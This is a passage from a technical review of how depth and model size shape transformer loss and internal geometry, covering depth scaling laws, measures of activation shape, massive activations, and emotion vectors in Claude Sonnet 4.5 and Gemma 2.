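Liu and colleagues suggest that the exponent was 4 rather than 5 because the larger students had not finished training. Students of the teacher with independent weights also resembled Pythia internally. Their layers turned the stream by similar angles, these angles shrank in proportion to 1/depth, and the contributions of neighbouring layers were nearly at right angles to each other.

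The test confirms that each process can produce the predicted curve, but not which one occurs in language models. When the smooth teacher gave nearly all the probability to a few outputs, its students learned slowly and their exponent stayed near 1. The same may happen in language models, because the next token in real text is often highly predictable. Liu and colleagues argue that the data term in their formula accounts for the effects of unfinished training. But learning errors inside the layers would depend on depth and training together, and the formula has no term that combines the two.

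Large angles between neighbouring contributions are not reliable evidence against a smooth underlying process either. Neighbouring contributions were better aligned in students of the smooth teacher than in the other students, but the angles between them were still far from zero.

Neither teacher contained a hierarchy of concepts, so the experiment can't show how loss would fall with depth if students had to compose simpler results into more complex ones.

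### New abilities can produce the same curve

Suppose that language requires a long list of skills, that a model with n layers can learn only the first n, and that lacking skill k adds 1/k² to the loss. The remaining loss is

1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + 1/(n+3)² + …

which is approximately 1/n. It comes to 0.041 at 24 layers and 0.021 at 48. Here every added layer brings a new ability and no layer averages anything, but the loss still halves when the depth doubles.

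*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) gives a less artificial case, covering models with linear attention, a simplified form without softmax. Peng and colleagues reproduced the predicted behaviour in experiments in which models with a few layers learned the strongest directions in the data almost perfectly, while weaker directions needed many more layers. The sum over all directions gave a power law whose exponent depended on the data. Softmax attention removed this ordering in their toy tasks. This result favours averaging, but they caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

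Loss is also an average over all tokens, so a large gain on a few of them can look like a small gain on all of them. If a deeper model raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.9 on 1% of tokens, and changed nothing else, its loss would fall by 0.045, which is most of the 0.06 in the illustrative case. Tokens in arithmetic and code, where performance fell most when Shrestha and colleagues deleted layers, could plausibly show gains of this kind.

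Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their loss formula from first principles and can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

### The rival prediction of a depth threshold

Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, predict a different relation between depth and width. They use separation rank to measure how well a network relates different parts of its input. They divide the input tokens into two halves and write the output as a sum of products, each a function of one half times a function of the other. The separation rank is the smallest number of products needed. A network with a rank of 1 can't model interactions between the two halves.

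They proved their results for attention layers without softmax, normalization or nonlinear activations. Each layer uses its input three times, so the number of inputs the network combines grows roughly as 3ⁿ, where n is the number of layers. Up to a depth of about log₃ d, where d is the network's width, the logarithm of the separation rank grows exponentially with depth, and a shallower network would need an enormous width to match it. Beyond that depth, width becomes the bottleneck and the logarithm of the rank grows only in proportion to d × n, so adding layers and adding width help about equally. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, the threshold is between eight and nine layers.

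Levine and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and up to about 600 million parameters. For each depth, they found the width beyond which a deeper network with the same number of parameters did better. The results closely followed

ln d = 5.04 + 0.0555n

which has the predicted logarithmic form but a very different scale. Each doubling of width calls for about 12.5 more layers, whereas log₃ d rises by only 0.63. The theorem therefore explains the shape of the curve better than its size.

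According to the fit, the best depth for a model with 175 billion parameters is 80 layers, whereas GPT-3, which is that size, has 96. At a trillion parameters, the best depth is 95 layers. If the width and depth exponents were both 1, the best depth would grow as the cube root of the parameter count, from 80 layers to about 143 over the same range.

A logarithmic rule for depth goes with a depth term that decays exponentially, and the two kinds of decay are hard to tell apart over a short range:

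| Layers | Proportional to 1/depth | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 48 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 72 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 96 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

Liu and colleagues chose a power law partly because total loss seems to follow a power law in the number of parameters, without the logarithmic corrections that an exponential depth term would introduce. This argument is reasonable but indirect.

Other evidence on the best depth conflicts with both rules. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes and found that the preferred depth grew as the parameter count to the power 0.46, faster than its cube root. For the formula above to match this, the depth exponent would have to be only about 0.6 times the width exponent. But their largest models had just 50 million parameters, and Liu and colleagues expect their own formula to work less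 well for small models. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, report that extra layers can even raise the loss at a fixed width, though their result comes from single training runs.

### Groups of layers with a shared role

Layers can have different functions and still average their errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several groups of layers, each with its own function, and that the averaging happens within each group. A deeper model would have the same groups with more layers in each.

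If a computation has g steps and n/g layers share each step, the error from one step has variance gσ²/n. If the errors of the g steps are independent, their sum has variance g²σ²/n, which is 4σ²/n for two steps and 16σ²/n for four. The loss is proportional to 1/depth in both cases, so the number of distinct steps the model performs can't be inferred from the exponent.

This would reconcile averaging with the four stages of inference proposed by Lad and colleagues, and with the change in the layers' role halfway through Llama 3.1 70B. It also fits the finding that Qwen 2.5 models tend to match at equal relative depth. The extra layers would then refine representations, even though the model as a whole composes several steps and may change its geometry between them.

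As evidence for such groups, Liu and colleagues traced how Pythia 12B completes "The space needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They made the model fail by adding noise to the vectors for "space needle", then restored the original vector at one layer and position at a time. Restoring a vector for the landmark recovered the correct answer in an earlier group of layers, and restoring the one for "downtown" did so in a later group. They compared this with published traces from three other models with 28 to 48 layers and found that the groups spanned more layers in deeper models, roughly in proportion to depth.

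The trace covers one sentence, and the five smaller Pythia models tested gave "Seattle" too little probability to be informative. The trace shows where the information is available but doesn't identify which layer computed it, because restoring the vector after layer 12 brings back everything that layers 1 to 12 added at that position. Neighbouring layers may therefore give similar results even if each performs a different step.

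Some groups of layers may also stay the same size as models get deeper. If the first 15 layers only parsed the input, in line with Wolfram and Schein's suggestion, and the rest averaged their errors, going from 24 to 48 layers would increase the averaging layers from 9 to 33. This would shrink the depth term by a factor of 3.7, whereas the fitted exponent of 1.2 gives a factor of 2.3. The Chinchilla losses fit better if only a small group, such as the first and last layers, stays the same size and the other groups grow in proportion to depth.

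## The shape of the whole activation space across layers and model sizes

Loss curves don't show whether extra layers change a model's geometry, but researchers can measure it directly. One way is to collect the residual stream vectors of many tokens or texts at one layer, then measure how closely they point in the same direction and how many directions they spread over. These measures describe the shape of the whole cloud of vectors without requiring a list of concepts.

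By some of these measures, the cloud of activations flattens in the middle layers and spreads out again near the last layer. A single token with an enormous vector causes much of this flattening, so we can learn little from the flattening about how concepts are arranged. The shape differs less between model sizes than between layers. One study claims, on weak evidence, that scale restructures legal reasoning but not mathematics or science.

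### Three measures of shape

**Anisotropy** is the tendency of vectors to point the same way. A common measure is the average cosine between random pairs of vectors x and y:

A = average of (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Adding 3 to the third coordinate of both raises the cosine to 0.9, although the difference between the vectors is the same as before. Another measure is the share of the total squared length that lies along the single strongest direction:

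p₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Here σ₁², σ₂² and so on are the squared lengths along perpendicular directions, summed over all the vectors and ordered from largest to smallest. In the example, p₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

The **participation ratio** counts the directions a cloud occupies and gives more weight to those with more variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's principal axes, then

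PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two equal variances of 1 give 4/2 = 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82 = 1.22, so the weaker direction barely counts.

**Intrinsic dimension** is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the cloud. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number gives the position on the circle. Estimates use distances to nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, doubling the distance from a point takes in about 2^d times as many neighbours, so when d is high most of them are almost equally far away. The Levina–Bickel estimator uses the distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

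d = (k − 1) / [ln(r_k/r₁) + ln(r_k/r₂) + … + ln(r_k/r_(k−1))]

Nearest-neighbour distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 give an estimated intrinsic dimension of 2.0, while distances of 1.7, 1.9 and 2 give 9.4. A simpler estimator, TwoNN, uses only each point's two nearest neighbours.

Rotating the cloud or scaling it uniformly doesn't change any of these measures, but it can change some other dimension counts. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) studies one that compares the cloud with a version in which each coordinate's values are shuffled separately. In one test, changing the coordinate system changed this count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the variances along the principal axes and the model's outputs stayed the same.

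### Compression in the middle layers

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports the average cosine at every layer in five model families. It rose above 0.85 around mid-depth in all the models, although it also dipped to 0.57 in XGLM-4.5B. It reached at least 0.99 in some layers of the OPT and Qwen3 models. In most families it fell sharply over the last two layers.

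Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured entropy, which is closely related to the participation ratio. They divide the squared length along each direction by the total to get shares pⱼ, and compute

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The exponential of H is another count of directions. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.38. A variant of this entropy that squares the shares equals the logarithm of the participation ratio when both are computed from the same squared lengths.

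Across the tokens of a single prompt, entropy dipped in the middle layers of Pythia 410M. It stayed high in BERT, which reads a text in both directions, and was fairly flat in Mamba, which doesn't use attention. An image model that predicts patches in sequence showed the same pattern as Pythia, but four other vision models did not. Skean and colleagues therefore attribute the dip to training on next-item prediction, although Mamba is also trained this way. The outputs of the sublayers were only mildly compressed, and the large drop in entropy appeared after the model added them to the residual stream.

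They also used each layer's vectors to represent texts in 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers slightly favours the intermediate ones, but chance is unlikely to produce a 16-point gap. The late layers apparently do more than add precision, since they make the representation less useful for these tasks.

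Intrinsic dimension doesn't follow entropy. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension for six small models rose over the early layers and then fell toward the output. The paper also cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found a high-dimensional phase in the middle layers of several model families. The middle layers can therefore look compressed when measured by entropy but expanded when measured by intrinsic dimension. Entropy depends on which directions hold most of the squared length, so one dominant direction can lower it. TwoNN instead uses nearest-neighbour distances, which depend on how similar vectors differ from one another.

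### One token with an enormous vector

In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream grow to thousands of times their typical size at certain tokens, usually the marker that begins the text. Researchers call these values massive activations. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that they appeared at the same layers as the drop in entropy in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. Attention heads also began to put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In Pythia 410M, this happened at layer 5 regardless of the prompt.

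A drop in entropy is a mathematical consequence of such a large vector. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that

p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Suppose a prompt has 99 ordinary tokens with vectors of length 1, and a first token with a vector of length 100. Then M is 10,000 and R is 99, so p₁ is at least 0.99 even if α is 0. A participation ratio computed from the same squared lengths is at most 1.02. The ordinary tokens could all be at right angles to one another, which would give them a participation ratio of 99 on their own, and the figure for the whole prompt would still be close to 1.

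An intervention on Llama 3 8B supports this explanation. Removing what the first layer's feed-forward sublayer adds to the first token kept entropy at 0.4–0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations developed in several stages, and eliminating the compression required removing all of them.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three phases on this basis. In the first 20% of the layers, attention mixes information between tokens. From there to about 85% of the depth, attention sinks limit the mixing and the representation is compressed. The last layers refine it for the output. The intervention is good evidence that massive activations cause the low entropy. It does not establish the further claim that the middle layers discard redundant information, because massive activations would lower the entropy even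 if every ordinary token kept all of its information.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to a single layer, and reports that their direction then stays stable and reduces the diversity of later representations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that a different arrangement of normalization can suppress massive activations without removing attention sinks.

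Leaving out the first token would not remove every such distortion. Few random pairs include that token, so average cosines above 0.85 imply that ordinary tokens share a large common component, like the third coordinate in the anisotropy example. One coordinate that varies a lot can also dominate the participation ratio. A cloud with a variance of 1 along each of 100 axes has a participation ratio of 100. If a layer adds an axis with a variance of 1,000, the ratio falls to 1.21, although relations within the original 100 dimensions are unchanged. A large shift in these statistics therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has formed new concepts or lost old ones.

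### Do the measures identify the most useful layer?

If the shape of a layer's activation cloud reflected what the layer is good for, one could choose a layer without labelled examples. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading Between the Layers*, using 25 mostly small models and 13 datasets. Their main results cover encoders, which read the whole text at once, in 383 combinations of model, dataset and settings. For each measure of shape, they chose the layer with the most favourable value, trained a probe there, and compared its score with that of a probe on the last layer.

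| How the layer was chosen | Gain over the last layer (points) |
|---|---|
| Best layer, found by testing all of them | 3.00 |
| Combined index | 1.20 |
| Effective rank | 0.45 |
| Participation ratio | −0.71 |
| Low anisotropy | −0.88 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.90 |

On average, choosing a layer by any of the three measures defined above was worse than taking the last one. Effective rank did somewhat better, although it also counts directions. It calculates the count from entropy and uses lengths instead of squared lengths, which gives weaker directions more weight. For variances of 9 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75 and the participation ratio is 1.22.

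The combined index adds up effective rank, the fit of the spectrum to a power law, a stability term that includes intrinsic dimension, and a preference for layers about 80% of the way through the model. That preference comes from earlier probing studies rather than from the activations themselves, and without it the gain falls to 0.73 points. Batra and colleagues tested the four small models that generate text from left to right only on multiple-choice questions, where the index gained just 0.11 points.

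The best layer also depended on how the researchers turned a text into one vector. It was in the first third of the model in 61% of runs when they averaged over all the tokens, and in the last third in 67% of runs when they used a special summary token. No single layer is always the most useful, so a measure of shape can't be used to identify one. Skean and colleagues did find strong relationships between such measures and task scores in Pythia 410M, but these may not be a reliable guide to choosing layers in other models.

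### A claim that scale restructures reasoning

Skean and colleagues found that the dip in entropy was deeper in larger Pythia models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. They interpret this as a sign that larger models are better at distilling relevant features, but larger massive activations would also deepen the dip. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found that intrinsic dimension changed little with model size, peaking at about 19–22 in all six models, although their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048.

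In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) makes the much stronger claim that scale triggers "phase transitions" in some kinds of reasoning and leaves others unchanged. Anderson compares Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 70B, both instruction-tuned, on four sets of problems: 7,473 from GSM8K, 5,000 Supreme Court opinions to classify by subject, 500 science questions and 164 programming tasks. Each model wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning, and Anderson recorded the final layer's vector at every token.

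The main measure, d95, is the number of principal axes needed to capture 95% of the variance. Another measure, alignment, is how closely each response's displacement from its first vector to its last matches the average displacement.

| Domain | d95, 8B | d95, 70B | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 | +0.22 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 | −0.01 |
| Science | 237 | 235 | +0.15 |
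| Code | 115 | 92 | +0.18 |

Anderson describes the change in law as "crystallization", calls science and mathematics invariant, and says code forms distinct clusters. The extraction procedure was the same for both models, and both always output their most probable token. Anderson's confidence intervals for the changes in alignment exclude zero for every domain except mathematics. Anderson acknowledges that comparing two sizes from one family can't distinguish a sharp transition from a gradual change. The two models also come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

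The measurements have more serious problems. Anderson computed d95 across problems using each problem's vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. In the final layer, this vector mainly determines the next token. If the 70B model began its legal answers more uniformly, d95 could fall without any change in how the model reasons about law. More uniform beginnings and endings could also raise alignment.

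The value 501 is also suspicious because it appears for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both, despite the different texts and widths. This would happen if the analysis computed only 500 axes and reported 501 whenever they fell short of 95%. If so, the true values for mathematics could be anywhere above 500 in both models, and the matching results would not establish that its geometry stayed the same.

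A similar limit may explain what Anderson calls a tenfold "untangling" of legal reasoning, a fall from 9.82 to 0.98 in the ratio of d95 across problems to d95 within a response. The d95 within a response was apparently 51 in the smaller model, since 501/51 is 9.82, and must have been about 280 in the larger one. This increase accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, and a limit of 50 axes in one run but not the other could have caused it. The ratio for science also fell, from 4.65 to 1.03, which fits poorly with the description of science as invariant.

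Sample size also affects comparisons between domains. The vectors from 164 programming tasks can vary along at most 163 axes, so code would look compact in any model.

Anderson also reports that consecutive steps from token to token have an average cosine of about −0.4 in every domain and at both sizes, and suggests that attention and feed-forward sublayers pull in opposite directions. But unrelated vectors would give about −0.5, because each step ends where the next one begins, so an unusual vector produces a step toward it and then a step away.

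The study therefore gives little reason to believe that scale restructures legal reasoning. Its estimates of intrinsic dimension, which don't depend on a count of axes, were roughly 15–25 in all conditions. A much better test would compare models of several sizes from one release, with equal samples and no limit on the number of axes.

### Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) studied six Qwen3 models by grouping activation vectors according to the word that comes next. They took 320 common words from a set of simple stories and collected the vectors at the token before each occurrence. They then averaged each word's vectors to get its centroid. To classify a vector, they projected it onto the direction of every centroid and chose the word with the largest projection.

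The radius of a word's cloud is the typical distance of its vectors from the centroid, divided by the centroid's length. A word's strongest rival is the other word along whose direction its vectors scatter most. These are averages over words at the layer where classification worked best:

| Parameters | Layers | Best layer | Radius | Share of scatter toward rival | Cosine with rival | Tail exponent | Accuracy |
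|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 28 | 27 | 1.98 | 0.241 | 0.576 | 21.9 | 40.6% |
| 1.7B | 28 | 26 | 2.09 | 0.212 | 0.542 | 13.9 | 47.4% |
| 4B | 36 | 34 | 2.05 | 0.202 | 0.526 | 12.7 | 51.9% |
| 8B | 36 | 34 | 2.12 | 0.188 | 0.514 | 11.3 | 54.0% |
| 14B | 40 | 37 | 2.10 | 0.186 | 0.504 | 11.3 | 55.6% |
| 32B | 64 | 61 | 2.20 | 0.175 | 0.503 | 11.4 | 56.6% |

The clouds' radius grows slightly with model size, but a smaller share of the scatter points toward the strongest rival. Multiplying the radius by this share gives the spread in that direction, which falls from about 0.48 of the centroid's length in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. This is close to refinement, because the noise that causes errors shrinks even though the total noise does not.

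The centroids also move apart a little, from an angle of 55° (a cosine of 0.576) to 60° (0.503). This could come from a change in how the words are arranged or from a smaller component common to all the words. If the centroids were at right angles apart from this component, shortening it by about 14% relative to the rest would account for the change.

The tail exponent describes how quickly extreme projections become rare. Far from the average, doubling the distance divides their frequency by about 2 to the power of the exponent, a factor of roughly 4 million for the smallest model and 2,700 for the largest. Larger models therefore have heavier tails, with more vectors very far from their centroid. Avidan and colleagues can't link this to the gain in accuracy. In their theory, heavier tails act like a larger radius, which would tend to lower accuracy.

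Little of the improvement coincides with added depth. The two smallest models both have 28 layers, yet accuracy rises by 6.8 points between them, and the cosine and the exponent change more than at any later step. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters adds 24 layers but raises accuracy by only one point and hardly changes the cosine. The series therefore provides no evidence that extra layers in particular rearrange the words. It doesn't prove that depth is unimportant, because gains may diminish with size on such simple stories.

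The best layer was one to three layers before the last in every Qwen3 model, and four before the last in OLMo 2 13B. Skean and colleagues found that the best layer was around mid-depth. The results probably differ because predicting the next word is much closer to the model's training objective than summarizing a text is.

### The same shape with different relations

Relations between concepts can also change while the shape stays the same. In the earlier example of three concepts, suppose a layer swapped the positions of b and c. The cosine between a and b would fall from 0.8 to 0, and the cosine between a and c would rise from 0 to 0.8. Anisotropy, participation ratio and intrinsic dimension would not change, because the same three positions would still be occupied.

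A new concept may also add too little variance to change the participation ratio much. If activations have a variance of 1 along each of ten axes and a layer adds an eleventh axis with a variance of 0.1, the ratio rises only from 10 to 10.2, even though the new axis could represent something the model had not represented before.

An experiment by Avidan and colleagues shows how much participation ratio and intrinsic dimension can miss. They rotated each word's cloud about its centroid by a different random rotation. This preserved the centroids, the radii and the distances between vectors of the same word, so each cloud's participation ratio and intrinsic dimension did not change. Yet accuracy in Qwen3 8B rose from 54% to 100%. The model's width is 4,096, so a random rotation leaves only about 1/64 of the scatter along any given direction, and the spread toward the strongest rival word fell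 from roughly 0.40 of the centroid's length to 0.03. A layer could not easily do this, because the researchers used the correct word to choose each rotation.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) measured relations between chosen conditions instead. The models learned by trial and error to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words. A hidden context sometimes switched, which reversed all the correct answers. One measure, parallelism, is high if switching context shifts the activations in the same direction for different words.

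Measures of the whole cloud can't detect whether a change of context moves different words' vectors in the same direction. Suppose two words each have a vector in two contexts, and the four vectors lie at the corners of a square. If switching from the first context to the second moves both words straight across from the left side to the right, the shifts are parallel. Swapping one word's two vectors makes the shifts opposite, but the four points still form the same square, with a participation ratio of 2.

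Zeng and Wang found this kind of structure mainly in the middle and higher layers of Llama and Qwen models, in sessions where the model inferred the switch from a single error. Lower layers already distinguished the nonsense words. Larger models made the inference more often, and training that imposed the structure on higher layers increased the frequency 2.7-fold. This is better evidence that the geometry affects the computation than a change in the participation ratio would be, but the method requires choosing the concepts in advance, as do studies of emotion vectors.

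## Emotion concepts in Gemma 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 across sizes and layers

Researchers can test geometry more directly with emotion vectors, because they can compare the similarities among a fixed list of concepts in every layer and model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Hollowell then applied the same procedure to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

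About two-thirds of the way through their layers, the three sizes of Gemma 2 arrange the emotions almost identically, although the larger models give slightly less weight to the difference between pleasant and unpleasant ones. The models differ more in how early they reach this arrangement. The two smaller models reach it about a quarter of the way through, and the largest only halfway through. It is hard to attribute either difference to extra layers, because Google trained the largest model by a different method and much of the shared arrangement is already present in the words of the stories used to extract the vectors.

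### How to extract an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, 205,200 in all. They ran the stories back through the model and computed one vector per emotion at each layer:

1. Average the residual stream over each story's tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average these results over the 1,200 stories for emotion e to get mₑ.
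3. Subtract the average over all the emotions: vₑ = mₑ − (m₁ + … + m₁₇₁)/171.
4. Run emotionally neutral texts through the model, find the principal axes that hold half the variance of their activations, and remove the part of vₑ that lies along those axes.

Step 3 removes whatever the stories have in common, including the large shared component that makes ordinary activations point the same way. Each vector therefore describes an emotion relative to the average emotion, so joy and sadness can have a negative cosine. Step 4 removes directions along which activations vary a lot in any text, which probably track things like length and formatting.

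Most of the analysis used a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The first principal component of the 171 vectors explained 26–27% of their variance and separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones (valence). It correlated at 0.81 with human valence ratings, which were available for 45 of the emotions. The second component explained 14–15% of the variance and tracked arousal, or intensity, with a correlation of 0.66.

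### Fourteen layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the arrangement changes with depth by comparing the similarity tables at 14 evenly spaced layers in the central portion of the model. They describe the arrangement as relatively stable through most of the model, particularly from the early-middle to the late layers. Outsiders can't check this because the measurement requires the model's activations. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed the number of layers, so "two-thirds of the way" can't be converted to a layer number. The sample leaves out both ends of the stack, so it would miss a change confined to the last few layers.

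Although the table is stable, the later layers still change how strongly emotion vectors respond to context. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. In the early layers, the dose did not systematically affect the activation of the "terrified" vector. In the late layers, the dangerous dose raised it, most sharply just before the model's reply. Similarly, early layers responded to the emotion word in "not feeling" an emotion much as they did in "feeling" it, and only in later layers did the activation for the negated emotion fall to near zero.

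Later layers therefore change which emotions are active at a given token, while the similarities among the emotion vectors stay roughly the same. The similarity table can't show these token-level changes because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories.

In dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other participant's. The two vectors for the same emotion are nearly at right angles, but the two sets have very similar tables. A larger model could therefore gain another set of emotion vectors for a new purpose, and comparing the original table between models would show no change.

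### Agreement among the Gemma 2 models

Hollowell's first study, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (September 2026), examined the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which is trained only to predict text. The October follow-up covered the base and instruction-tuned versions at all three sizes. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a new set of the same size and design. Hollowell gave all six models the same text.

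The main comparison used layer 17 of 26 in the 2B models, 28 of 42 in the 9B models and 31 of 46 in the 27B models. Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 0 is the stream after the first layer has run. Hollowell made nine comparisons of similarity tables, between sizes and between the base and tuned versions of each size. The cosine between tables ranged from 0.9917 to 0.9964.

If two tables have a cosine of c, the best rescaled copy of one leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the other's sum of squared entries unexplained. At a cosine of 0.9917, that is 1.7%. The choice of stories alone would produce some difference, so Hollowell resampled each model's stories and compared the resulting tables. In every model, 95% of these comparisons gave a cosine of at least 0.9976, leaving at most 0.5% unexplained. The models differ by slightly more than sampling noise.

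At this depth, the arrangement of the emotions also changed little between 2 and 27 billion parameters. As a group, the differences between sizes were no larger than those between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same size. Hollowell had predicted that size would matter more.

### Rigid maps from one model to another

Hollowell also tested whether one model's vectors could predict another's, using a rigid, or **Procrustes**, map. This kind of map can only rotate or reflect the whole set of vectors and rescale it by a single factor, while the linear maps that Csordás and colleagues fitted between Qwen models can also stretch some directions more than others. A rigid map from a narrower model to a wider one preserves every angle between the vectors.

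For source vectors vₑ and target vectors wₑ, the map minimises

Σₑ |s Q vₑ − wₑ|²

where s is the common scale and Q is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The solution comes from a standard matrix decomposition:

1. Form the matrix M = Σₑ wₑvₑᵀ, which records how source and target coordinates vary together.
2. Decompose it as M = U D Vᵀ, where U and V each have perpendicular columns of length 1 and D is diagonal.
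3. Set Q = U Vᵀ. Dropping D discards the stretching and keeps only the rotation or reflection.

Hollowell fitted each map on four-fifths of the emotions and used it to predict the rest. A prediction succeeded if the nearest of the target model's 171 vectors was the one for the right emotion. All 171 predictions from the base 2B model to the base 27B model succeeded. No map did as well in 10,000 attempts with the emotion labels shuffled. Only one prediction failed across all 15 pairs of models, each tested in one direction.

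Finding the nearest vector is a fairly lenient test. The median cosine between a predicted vector and the true one was 0.972 for the main pair, an error of about 14°. In the base 27B model, "afraid" and "scared" are only 9° apart. The prediction for "afraid" can be off by 14° and still be closer to "afraid" than to "scared", because in a space of thousands of dimensions the error is unlikely to point toward "scared".

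The match involves more than valence and arousal. After Hollowell removed the two leading components from each model, 96.5% of the predictions still succeeded. Predictions that used only the ten leading components of the source vectors succeeded 74% of the time, and those that used forty succeeded 99% of the time. The models therefore share many finer distinctions among emotions.

### How much comes from the words themselves?

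A shared arrangement could arise before any layer runs, because all six models were given the same stories, and stories about fear contain different words from stories about pride. To measure this, Hollowell built a second set of vectors by the same procedure, but averaged the initial vectors that the embedding table assigns to each story's tokens, without running any layers.

In all six models, the leading component of the emotion vectors from the embedding tables correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48–0.51, compared with 0.71–0.78 at the main layer. Rigid maps between the embedding tables matched every held-out emotion, for every pair of models in both directions. The median cosines were 0.943–0.958, below the 0.969–0.982 at the main layer. The layers seem to bring the models slightly closer together, but most of the agreement is already present in the embedding tables.

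The emotions' names don't explain this, since the instructions for each story prohibited naming its emotion, and a check of 300 stories found no violations. The other words in the stories are apparently informative enough.

Hollowell divided the 100 topics into two halves, then took one model's vectors from one half and the other model's from the other half. The fitted maps matched 87–92% of held-out emotions. Another baseline, which used no language model, counted the words in the stories and compared the counts between the two halves. It matched 88%. Success at this matching task is therefore weak evidence that two models' layers perform the same computation.

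Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the geometry surprising, and expected that even a simple embedding model applied to the stories might produce a similar one.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* also tests the emotion vectors on 723 documents from outside the stories. Emotions with similar vectors tended to be active at the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907 between the two kinds of similarity. Part of this correlation is automatic, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction give similar readings on almost any text. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model treats the emotions alike.

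Arousal is the main exception to the lexical explanation. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.13–0.18 in the embedding tables, where it was never statistically significant, and 0.36–0.67 at the main layer. This may be because intensity depends more on the situation than on individual words, but Hollowell's tests can't confirm this.

### Larger models give valence less weight

The one clear effect of size at the main layer was on the leading component, which tracks valence in every model:

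| Model | Leading component's share of variance | Participation ratio | Correlation with valence | Arousal correlation (second component) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 6.90 | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 7.34 | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 8.39 | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 6.88 | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 7.61 | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 8.27 | 0.772 | 0.578 |

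The leading component's share of the variance fell by almost five percentage points as model size increased, although Hollowell had predicted a rise. The drop was about as large without the cleaning in step 4. The participation ratio, a measure of how many directions share the variance, rose by about 1.5. Intrinsic dimension, which depends on distances between nearest neighbours, stayed near 4.3 at every size, but Hollowell did not estimate its uncertainty.

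The leading component's falling share and the rising participation ratio are one finding. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In the base models, the leading component's squared share falls from 0.100 to 0.071, which would raise the ratio from 6.9 to about 8.6 if nothing else changed. The actual figure is 8.4, so there is no sign that the remaining variance has spread more evenly.

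The change is also modest. Shrinking every vector's valence component by 11% and leaving everything else the same would reduce the leading share from 31.6% to 26.7%. The cosine between two typical emotions that have the same valence but are otherwise unrelated would fall from about 0.32 to 0.27. A change in geometry this small is compatible with similarity tables that agree above 0.99.

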